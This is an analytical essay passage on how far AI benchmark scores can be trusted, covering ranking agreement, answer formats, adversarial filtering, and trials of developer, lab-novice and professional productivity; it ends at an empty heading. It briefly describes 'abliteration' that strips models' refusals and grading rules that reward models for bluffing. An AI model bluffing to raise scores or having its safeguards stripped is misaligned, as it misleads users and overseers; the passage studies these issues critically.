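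They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, which means the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before the training, even two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more (0.55) than the average pair.

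So about half of the disagreement may have come from uneven practice. This supports the idea of a general ability, at least for models that will be trained further. But when evaluators test models as released, a designer's choice of question type still favors developers who trained on that type, even if the designer didn't intend it. All 61 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and today's leading models may have had more even practice.

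### When the gap is large

Models whose scores are far apart usually keep their order when the test items change. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found this with five benchmarks that check whether a model will help with harmful requests. Each benchmark has its own requests and its own scoring method, and the researchers combined every set of requests with every scoring method. They left one scoring method out of the rankings because it labeled almost every answer unsafe.

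Among 13 open models, Google's Gemma 2 was always one of the three safest. Two models modified by "abliteration", which stops a model refusing requests, were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle changed rank much more, and one adapted for finance moved across nine places.

Changing the scoring method usually made more difference than changing the requests. The share of unsafe answers varied by a median of 15.5 percentage points when the researchers swapped scoring methods and 9.9 when they swapped requests. They treat this comparison as suggestive because it covers only 13 models. A scoring rule is part of an item and contains a judgement about what counts as harmful, so two teams could make the same requests and rank the middle models differently.

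The capability studies had similar results. Llama2-70b and Yi-34b kept their places when Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answers, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently beat the smaller open models on both parts of Global MMLU. But these comparisons are between models of very different sizes, and the safety study included models that someone had deliberately made unsafe. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between two leading models whose scores differ by a point or two.

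For those buyers, luck and narrow gaps between scores are enough to explain many changes of first place, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that they often do. Differences in what designers value also matter, especially when a buyer needs one subject and the benchmark mostly covers others. These studies give little evidence that a reasonable change of subject would often reverse a ten-point lead. However, most of them counted how many places models moved and didn't record the size of the leads that were reversed, so they don't show how large a lead must be before such a change is unlikely to reverse it.

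### An experiment on reversals

Researchers could test whether different items would put a different model first by extending the proposed study in which nurses, mechanics and history teachers write their own tests. Each team would write 4,000 questions, all in the same format and scored the same way.

The researchers would split each team's questions at random into two tests of 2,000. They would count how often two models changed order between tests by the same team and between tests by different teams. Luck and narrow gaps between scores would affect both counts about equally. Any extra reversals between teams would come from what the teams had chosen to ask.

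The researchers should also sort the reversals by the size of the lead. If two models differed on 20% of the questions, the standard error of a lead on each test would be 1 point, so leads of 5 points would seldom disappear by chance. People who believe in a general ability would expect tests from different teams to reverse such leads no more often than tests from a single team. If tests from different teams often reversed them, the critics would be right that designers' priorities can decide which model comes first. The researchers could then repeat the experiment after giving every model the same practice, to see how many of the extra reversals came from uneven preparation.

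## Whether format and difficulty decide how competent a model looks

A model can rank first on a benchmark and still be bad at the job. Claims such as "the public knows little about politics" or "this model has reached expert level" depend on how high the scores are, and by asking easier or harder questions, a designer can often raise or lower the scores without changing the ranking.

### The Chief Justice again

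The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people to say in their own words what job William Rehnquist held. Its coders gave credit only for answers that included both "Chief Justice" and "Supreme Court", so they counted a person who called him a Supreme Court justice as ignorant.

Boudreau and Lupia describe a telephone survey of 259 people in which James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira compared this method with multiple choice. Under the strict rule, 12% of those who heard the open-ended question got it right. Another 30% knew that Rehnquist was on the Supreme Court but didn't say that he was Chief Justice. Of those who chose from three names, 71% picked Rehnquist.

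Some of the 71% guessed correctly. If everyone who didn't know had picked a name at random, about 57% must have known the answer. A researcher could therefore correctly report that 12%, 42% or 57% of the public knew who Rehnquist was. Recalling a man's exact title is harder than knowing roughly what he does or recognising his name in a short list.

Results from multiple-choice questions varied a great deal, although the format seemed fairer than open-ended questions and less likely to make people look ignorant. In 2012, 34% of people in one survey picked John Roberts as Chief Justice, compared with 69% in another.

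In March 2017 political scientists ran an experiment on a national sample of about 2,000 adults to find out why. They kept the question wording the same and varied the wrong answers. Some people chose between Roberts and well-known judges such as Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. Others chose between Roberts and people few Americans have heard of, such as Homer Stille Cummings. People saw either two or four wrong answers, plus a "don't know" option.

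In a study that asked people twelve questions, offering five options instead of three lowered the share of correct answers by 12 percentage points, and using plausible wrong answers lowered it by 24. People averaged 68% on the easiest multiple-choice version and 39% on the hardest, which was only 6 points easier than an open-ended question. When asked how many women sat on the Supreme Court, 28% or 74% of Americans correctly answered three, depending on the options.

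Lucky guesses can't explain most of this gap. If everyone who didn't know the answers had guessed at random, the shares who knew them would be about 24% and 52%, which are just as far apart. A better explanation is that the two versions test different things. A person who can tell Roberts from Scalia knows more about the Court than one who can only tell him from Cummings. Before calling the public ignorant, a researcher has to say which of these distinctions citizens should be able to make, and choosing any set of wrong answers involves a judgment about that.

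### Effort, time and "don't know"

People may also do badly because they aren't trying. *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them* (Prior and Lupia, 2006) reports the experiment that paid some participants a dollar for each correct answer. Just before the 2004 presidential election, Prior and Lupia asked more than 1,200 Americans 14 questions, most of them about campaign matters such as the candidates' positions on tax cuts. One group had a minute per question and no payment. The others were offered the dollar per correct answer, 24 hours to finish, or both.

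Extra time raised the number of correct answers by 18%, the dollar raised it by 11%, and the two together raised it by 24%. But these are percentages of a small number. The ordinary group averaged 4.5 correct answers, the paid group 5.0, and the group with both advantages about 5.6, which is only 40% of the questions. All four groups therefore fell short of the standard that voters should know most of these facts.

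Payment and extra time also changed the gaps between groups. Men answered about 0.8 more questions correctly than women under ordinary conditions and 1.3 more when everyone was paid, but men and women were about equally good at finding the answers when they had 24 hours. With only about 300 people in each condition, the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Having a day to look things up is closer to a voter's situation than a surprise quiz is. Similarly, a model tested with a search engine is closer to the one most people use than a model tested without it.

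Researchers disagree about how to treat "don't know" answers. Some people who give them may have a good idea of the answer but lack the confidence to say it. In one set of experiments that Boudreau and Lupia review, women said "don't know" more often than men, and discouraging that answer cut the men's lead by about half.

Miller and Orr gave 965 students eight questions with three possible answers each. When they removed the "don't know" option, the average share of correct answers rose from 61% to 70% and the share of wrong ones from 21% to 29%. Random guessing would have added about two wrong answers for every right one, so some students knew more than their "don't know" answers suggested.

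Sturgis, Allum and Smith reached the opposite conclusion from a British telephone survey. They asked people who had said "don't know" to guess whether three statements were true or false. The guesses were no better than chance on two of the statements, and about two-thirds were right on the third. Boudreau and Lupia think three statements are too few to settle the matter. Their objection is fair, but Miller and Orr's study is also limited, because its students weren't typical voters. In any case, the students' scores rose by only 9 points, much less than the 29 points that depended on the choice of wrong answers.

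### Models always guess

A model taking a multiple-choice test like MMLU can't say "don't know". If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% with four options per question. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options, which would reduce the score to 64%. A model that guessed every answer would fall from 25% to 10%. Extra options can also mislead a model that has only partly learned the answer. A lower score on MMLU-Pro could therefore come from fewer lucky guesses, more misleading options or harder questions, and the total alone doesn't show which.

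Open-ended tests also reward guessing if "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to make things up. A model that is only 5% sure of an answer has a small chance of gaining a point by giving it, and no chance if it says "I don't know". A developer who wants to rank high on the leaderboard will therefore prefer a model that always answers, even if its users would rather know when it is unsure.

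They suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. This removes the reward for bluffing, but as with the penalty in SimpleQA, someone still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. A model that looks knowledgeable with a threshold of zero may look reckless with one of 90%.

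### Keeping the questions that models fail

Benchmark designers can also lower scores through adversarial filtering. A writer proposes a question and its answer, and the organisers test the question on several current models. If the models answer correctly, the organisers reject the question or the writer makes it harder. People then review the remaining questions.

Suppose a model can answer 800 of 1,000 proposed questions. If the organisers remove those 800, it will score close to zero on the other 200. Someone who saw only the final test might conclude that the model knew almost nothing about the subject, although it had answered 80% of the original questions.

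SimpleQA used a mild version of this filter, which removed a question only if four models all got it right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter one. It accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, it allowed one model to be right, since the answer might have been a lucky guess.

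The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and others with graduate degrees. One contributor asked how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

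The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question that the models could not answer correctly. About 13,000 succeeded, and expert reviewers and the organisers narrowed these to a public set of 2,500 questions and a private set. Mathematics makes up 41% of the public set, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%.

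In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that these low scores are "partially by design". The scores were above zero because models don't always give the same answer twice, so a model could fail a question during filtering and get it right later.

A newer model has an advantage here, because nobody tested the questions on it and removed the ones it got right. This may explain some of the difference between GPT-4o's 2.7% and the 25.3% that GPT-5 scored in 2025. But Claude 4 Sonnet was also too new for the filter and scored only 7.8%, so GPT-5 probably did know a good deal more than GPT-4o. Stanford HAI also reports a 30-point gain in a single year, which would be hard to explain by the filter alone.

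### Wrong answers and false confidence

Adversarial filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have the wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter will remove 760 sound questions and keep 190. It will also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% in the pool to about 21% in the test.

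Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers were expected to spend at most about five minutes on a question and didn't have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, and released a smaller set that it had vetted.

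Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the benchmark's answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting disagreements differently raised the 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. These aren't quite error rates, because the expert who disagrees may be wrong. But if 15% of the answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, and a reader might mistake the missing 15 points for ignorance. The organisers have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

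The filter also distorts the results on calibration. The organisers asked each model how confident it was and compared this with how often it was right. GPT-4o's calibration error, a measure of the gap between the two, was 89%, and the organisers concluded that models fail to recognise when they can't answer a question. But a model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers keep only the 100 questions it got wrong, it will appear 90% sure and never right. GPT-4o may well have been overconfident in general, but a test made up of questions it got wrong is a poor way to measure how much.

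### An exam that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used models' failures to build the opposite kind of test. They wanted questions that most people can answer but leading models sometimes get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming.

They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is much easier to pass than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Even a question that each model answers correctly 97% of the time would pass about 46% of the time, because the five models make 20 tries in total. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such an advanced model. Then they wrote variants of each question that changed details such as names or layout but kept the same logic.

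Four people tried each original question with pen and paper. Kelly and colleagues dropped the questions that fewer than three of them could answer, and then those with unclear wording or doubtful answers. That left 136 families of four related questions, 544 in all. Human accuracy was 80.3% on the 315 original questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. Selection therefore raised the human score, whereas in Humanity's Last Exam it lowered the models' scores.

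The researchers scored the same answers in several ways. The table gives the share of questions a model got right on one try, the share of four-question families in which it got at least one of 16 tries right (four per question), and the share in which it got all 16 right. The researchers estimated these figures from six tries at every question.

| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
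|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Kelly and colleagues describe the difference between the last two columns as a gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. But the measure in the middle column is very lenient, because a model gets full credit for a family if it answers one of the four questions correctly once. Even the weakest model in the table scored 98.8% on that measure.

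The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Its results hardly ever varied between tries, so "unreliable" doesn't quite describe it either. It lost most of its points on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost points came from questions like these and half from answers that varied between tries.

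It is hard to say whether 86% is bad, because nobody asked people the same questions 16 times. A rough calculation suggests that people wouldn't do very well either, because small error rates add up quickly when every answer in a family must be right. If a person answers 90.8% of the questions correctly, always gives the same answer to a repeated question, and makes mistakes independently on the four variants, they would get everything right in only about 68% of the families. The real figure could be higher if people's mistakes are concentrated in a few families.

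The strict rule is still right for some purposes. A company that wants to read thousands of delivery labels without checking them needs a model that is right every time, so the 29.4-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the strict measure would matter to it. The gap on a single try is only 6.6 points, so someone who checks every answer anyway would lose much less by choosing Opus.

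Two other decisions changed the scores a good deal. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. Making Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering lowered its strict score from 80.5% to 63.1%. Its score fell by 42 points on mathematics and similar tasks but by only 3 on vision, where the models made most of their mistakes.

People and models also tended to get different questions wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The researchers had chosen the questions to make models fail, so the correlation would probably be different for ordinary questions. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model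 that can answer hard questions can answer all the easier ones, or that a model that miscounts objects must be bad at mathematics.

### How long a low score lasts

Designers make tests hard partly to delay saturation. Low scores on a hard test are useful for measuring progress, but people often take them to show what AI can't do.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly such a statement can go out of date. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to the technology news site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no model had solved before. Epoch declared the test saturated. The 5% fairly described how models did on those problems in July 2025, but anyone who took it to mean that research-level mathematics was beyond AI was wrong within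 14 months.

Replacing saturated tests can hide this kind of progress. If designers introduce a harder test whenever scores pass 90%, the leading models will usually seem to score in the middle of the range, however much they improve. A stricter scoring rule can have the same effect without new questions. When scored on one try, the five best models on Humanity's First Exam are within about 2 points of each other and close to the maximum, but on the strict measure they are spread over 12 points and seem to have plenty of room to improve.

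### What an absolute score can support

One correct solution refutes the claim that no model can solve a problem, provided the model hadn't seen the answer. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the same model might succeed with more reasoning, better tools or another try, and next year's model might succeed without them. But if someone claims that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake, one clear example proves them wrong. Humanity's First Exam is good evidence of this kind against blindly trusting current models with simple visual tasks.

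Evaluators can claim that a model knows a certain share of a subject only if their questions represent the subject and weren't chosen by looking at which ones models get wrong. So GPT-5's 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam didn't mean that it knew a quarter of what experts know. Kelly and colleagues point out that they chose their questions to expose blind spots, so GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on them, probably fails fewer than one in 45 simple everyday questions.

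Calling a model "expert level" also requires comparing it with experts. Hardly anyone could answer questions about both hummingbird tendons and Biblical Hebrew, so a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would mean that a model had matched a large group of specialists, each working in their own field. The organisers say that even such a score would show expert performance only on academic questions with definite answers, and wouldn't by itself mean that a model could do research independently.

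The safest absolute claims are about a known set of tasks and a standard that someone chose beforehand. The history teacher in Dhaka might require a model to get at least 85% of the questions on her syllabus right. She picks 50 at random, asks them as her pupils would, counts confident wrong answers as failures, and records "I don't know" separately. If the model answers all 50 questions and gets 48 right, its true rate on her syllabus is probably between about 87% and 99%. She can reasonably call it good enough for her class, and a colleague who wants 95% can decide from the same result to test it further.

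## Whether scores predict how well real work gets done

A model that gets 48 of the history teacher's 50 questions right might still do little to help her pupils learn. They might copy its answers without learning anything, or ask it things that weren't on her list. Its score would then have little predictive validity, meaning that it wouldn't predict how much they learn.

If benchmark scores predicted how well models do real work, that would weaken the objection that the questions build in their designers' idea of competence. For example, if the models that knew the founding dates of Colombian municipalities were also the ones that helped pupils most, a school choosing a tutor wouldn't need to care why the designers had asked about Colombia. If scores predict real work badly, they are more likely to reflect mostly what the designers found interesting or easy to mark, though bad predictions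 can have other causes.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmark success is often a poor guide to what people gain from using a model, and that evaluators seldom check whether scores predict those gains. A thorough check would measure how much several models with different scores help people. Most studies of real work have instead tested the best models available at the time. Such studies can show that a high-scoring model helps less than its score would lead people to expect, but not whether a higher-scoring model is a better choice than a lower-scoring one.

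### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's repair to a program by running automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code before deciding whether to accept the change. In March, METR (2026) reported on four maintainers' reviews of 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects. The changes covered 95 of its 500 tasks and came from five models released between 2024 and 2025. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

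Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Some of the code was rejected only for not following the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault.

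Better test results also did not always bring a similar rise in acceptance. Both rose considerably from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next model, Claude 4 Opus, passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Mostly, it produced fewer changes that failed the tests and more that passed them but were badly written.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a review. Tests can also be unfair to models. OpenAI points out that some check for one particular repair, so they may reject a different one that works. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found a wrongly rejected repair on only one of 27 tasks.

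### Experienced developers

A company that buys an AI coding tool usually hopes its programmers will finish their work sooner. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 developers on 246 tasks from their own projects. A simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own, so it was reasonable to expect AI to help the developers.

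The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economics experts expected a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took roughly 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were quite good at forecasting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6).

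These developers may have slowed down partly because they had little to gain from AI. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the programs were large and complicated. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They may also not have learned to use the tools, since only 44% had tried the main one, Cursor, before. But people with earlier experience of Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. More practice than that might still have helped.

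METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools. Its February report (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gains were larger, because the developers who most liked AI often refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

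The 19% slowdown describes tools from early 2025, not today's. METR (2026) concluded in a separate progress report that more recent models speed developers up materially. Benchmark scores rose between the two trials, and the tools' effect on developers' speed also improved. This is weak evidence that the scores predict something useful, because there are only two points in time and the data from the second are unreliable.

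### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Results like this raised the worry that a beginner with a chatbot could do dangerous laboratory work.

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA, which together stood in for the process of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

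That is four people against five, so the result can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on some other measures. On growing cells, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

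The same generation of models helped beginners far more on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and coding problems in biology. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices often had much longer. This gain in accuracy isn't directly comparable with a 1.4-fold gain in finished laboratory tasks, but anyone who used it to forecast the laboratory gain would have expected too much.

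Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't tell when a model was wrong or didn't know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem even on written questions, where models alone often did better than the novices using them.

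With other users, models have improved laboratory work. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 revise a method for copying DNA over several rounds of experiments, and the method became 79 times as efficient. This was a single success with one procedure, and it is weak evidence about how much models help beginners. But it is good evidence that the models' biological knowledge is useful for more than passing tests.

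### Thirteen models, five hundred professionals

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to a proper test of whether scores predict how well real work gets done. Merali assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or no AI, then timed them on short professional tasks such as revising a report. Experts in the same fields graded the results out of 7.

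In Merali's experiment, each extra year of model progress cut the time participants took on a task by about 8%. The reduction was about 11% on tasks that involved only analysis and writing. On tasks that needed other software, it was about 5%, which could be due to chance. Merali compared the models by release date and training compute, not by benchmark score. Since newer models generally score higher, the experiment provides only indirect evidence that scores predict how fast people work.

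Quality didn't follow the same pattern, as people who worked with the best models got about the same grades as people who worked with the weakest. On the analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it. When Merali had the models do these tasks alone, the best averaged more than 6. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so someone with one of the best models could probably have earned more by handing in its answer unchanged.

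An employer who upgraded to the higher-scoring model would therefore have got the same reports sooner, not better ones. But the participants used a plain chat window for tasks that took about 26 minutes, and people who work with a model every day for months may learn when to leave its drafts alone.

### Rankings on tasks that nobody has seen

Evaluators can more easily check whether a ranking holds on a second set of tasks. In a competition to build AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment, the organisers ranked teams on a public test and then on a hidden one. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between the two rankings of 0.69 for planning the work and −0.13 for carrying it out. The second figure comes from only 13 teams, so the true correlation could be from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning teams still scored 11.3 points lower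 on the hidden test.

Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to favour systems whose rank holds up on new tasks over those with the highest average. This is sensible, but a hidden test still doesn't measure real work directly, and the same people may have built their assumptions into both the hidden and public tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* has a similar limitation because it predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. If all the benchmarks leave out code quality, their scores can predict each other very well without helping a maintainer who wants to know whether a model writes good code.

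Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar comparison with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence. They plot models' ARC-AGI scores against ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and results on more ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and picking out names from text. Models that did better on the puzzles didn't always do better elsewhere. The paper relies on charts of a few models, and its ordinary tasks are benchmarks too. It gives some reason to doubt that ARC-AGI scores predict everyday usefulness, but it doesn't measure how poorly they predict it.

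Dhar and colleagues would rather measure "generality", which for a list of tasks amounts to

G = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ

where f is how well the model does on a task and q is how often that task comes up. They illustrate this with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who tests only the first two sports may end up with a robot that can't play polo. This avoids having to say what intelligence is, but somebody still has to choose the values of q, which can decide the ranking just as a test's mix of subjects can.

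### Which result to predict

People who agree that a test should predict real results may still disagree about which results. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. A benchmark might predict one of these well and the other badly. Both figures are also self-reported, and the developers in the 2025 trial had thought they were faster when they were slower. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

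An average score doesn't show how bad a model's worst results are, which matters to anyone who plans to run its code unchecked. ChatGPT 5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals on 74.9% of GDPval's tasks. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, asked OpenAI's Codex 5.2 to enter a 2016 statistics competition 20 times. Each entry was a program that had to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. Eight of the programs did about as well as middling human entries, but three didn't run and two made typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

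As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue, people rely on their values to choose which outcomes a test should have to predict, so a benchmark with predictive validity still depends on its designers' judgement.

Careful trials also take so long that, by the time they finish, they usually cover models few people still use and can't check the benchmark scores of newer ones. The biology trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Two new models came out during the eight weeks, and the organisers added them partway through.

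### Better-informed voters who end up worse off

A score can also fail to predict results because other people react to the person or model that earned it. In political science, for example, estimates of information effects, such as Althaus's, leave out how politicians might respond to better-informed voters.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, show with a mathematical model that the voters can then end up worse off. A politician serves one term and stands for re-election, and then either she or a challenger serves a second term. The voter's favourite policy is 0, and he loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and 0. With probability p, a politician is a moderate who always chooses 0. Otherwise she is an extremist whose favourite policy is θ if she belongs to one party and −θ if she belongs to the other. Everyone weights the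 first term by 1 − δ and the second by δ.

An informed voter sees the policy. Any policy other than 0 shows him that the incumbent is an extremist, and he votes her out. She therefore has no reason to compromise. She can choose 0 and win, which costs her (1 − δ)θ² in the first term. Or she can choose θ and lose, in which case her successor will be either θ or 2θ away from what she wants, at an expected cost of δ(pθ² + (1 − p)4θ²). She prefers to choose θ and lose when

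δ ≤ 1 / (5 − 3p)

An uninformed voter notices only how well off he is, which also depends on luck. The extremist can now improve her chances a little by moderating a little, so she settles on a policy between 0 and θ.

Suppose half of all politicians are moderates, θ is 1 and δ is 0.25. The limit in the formula is about 0.29, so an extremist facing an informed voter chooses 1 and loses the election. If she faces an uninformed voter, she chooses about 0.76. The voter's average losses are:

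| | Informed voter | Uninformed voter |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Second term | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Both, with the first counting three times as much | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The informed voter is better at removing extremists, so he loses less in the second term. But he is worse off overall, because his knowledge removed the extremist's reason to compromise in the first term. With other numbers, information helps him. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue only that evidence about voters' competence can't by itself show whether a democracy is working well, not that voters should be ignorant.

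A knowledge test that rated the informed voter as more competent would be right, even though it would wrongly predict who is better off. In Merali's experiment, the grades that models earned alone were also a fair measure of what they could do but failed to predict the quality of the finished work, in this case because people rewrote the drafts. Neither failure would show that someone had picked the wrong questions.

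The maintainers' reviews are better evidence for the critics, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests scored, with no user involved who could affect the result. The scores were too high largely because the benchmark's scoring rule left out things that maintainers cared about, such as whether other people could easily read the code. Leaving them out was a choice about what counts as competent programming, even if the designers made it only because tests are easy to run.

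### How far to trust a score

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. A low score could lead them to reject a model, but a high score was seldom enough to make them choose it. Those who worked on products or policy often found public benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, and some built their own. The sample is small and the interviews date from September 2024, but this caution about public benchmarks still looks sound.

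METR's figures for code support treating a low score on a test that resembles the work as a good reason to drop a model, and a high score as a reason to try it. Maintainers would seldom have wanted changes that failed SWE-bench's tests, but they were only about half as likely to accept changes that passed as they were to accept human-written code that the project had already accepted.

This habit also makes benchmarks look less useful than they are. If companies reject every model with a low score, the models they use will have similar scores, and differences in how well those models work will mostly come from other things. Similarly, height predicts little about who is the best player on a professional basketball team, because short players have already been screened out.

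The evidence also gives some support to using scores to follow progress over several years, since newer models saved Merali's participants time. It doesn't support turning a score into hours saved or a share of jobs that AI could do. A biology benchmark also can't show by itself how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as a worst case, because models and their users have both improved since the summer of 2025.

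People making an important decision need a trial with their own users. The teacher in Dhaka could use published scores to narrow the choice to two models, randomly assign each to half of her pupils, and compare the two groups' marks in a history exam taken without help. There would probably be a newer model by the end of term, but she would know whether pupils like hers learn anything from this kind of tool, which she could not have found out from any benchmark.

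## Who should decide what counts as good conduct in safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks contain many questions that no reference book can settle, such as whether a model should help pupils write a speech attacking the government. The answer keys record somebody's view of how a model ought to behave. These values are openly part of the test, because its designers set out to measure good conduct. People argue mainly about whose idea of good conduct the test should use.

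### How a safety test works

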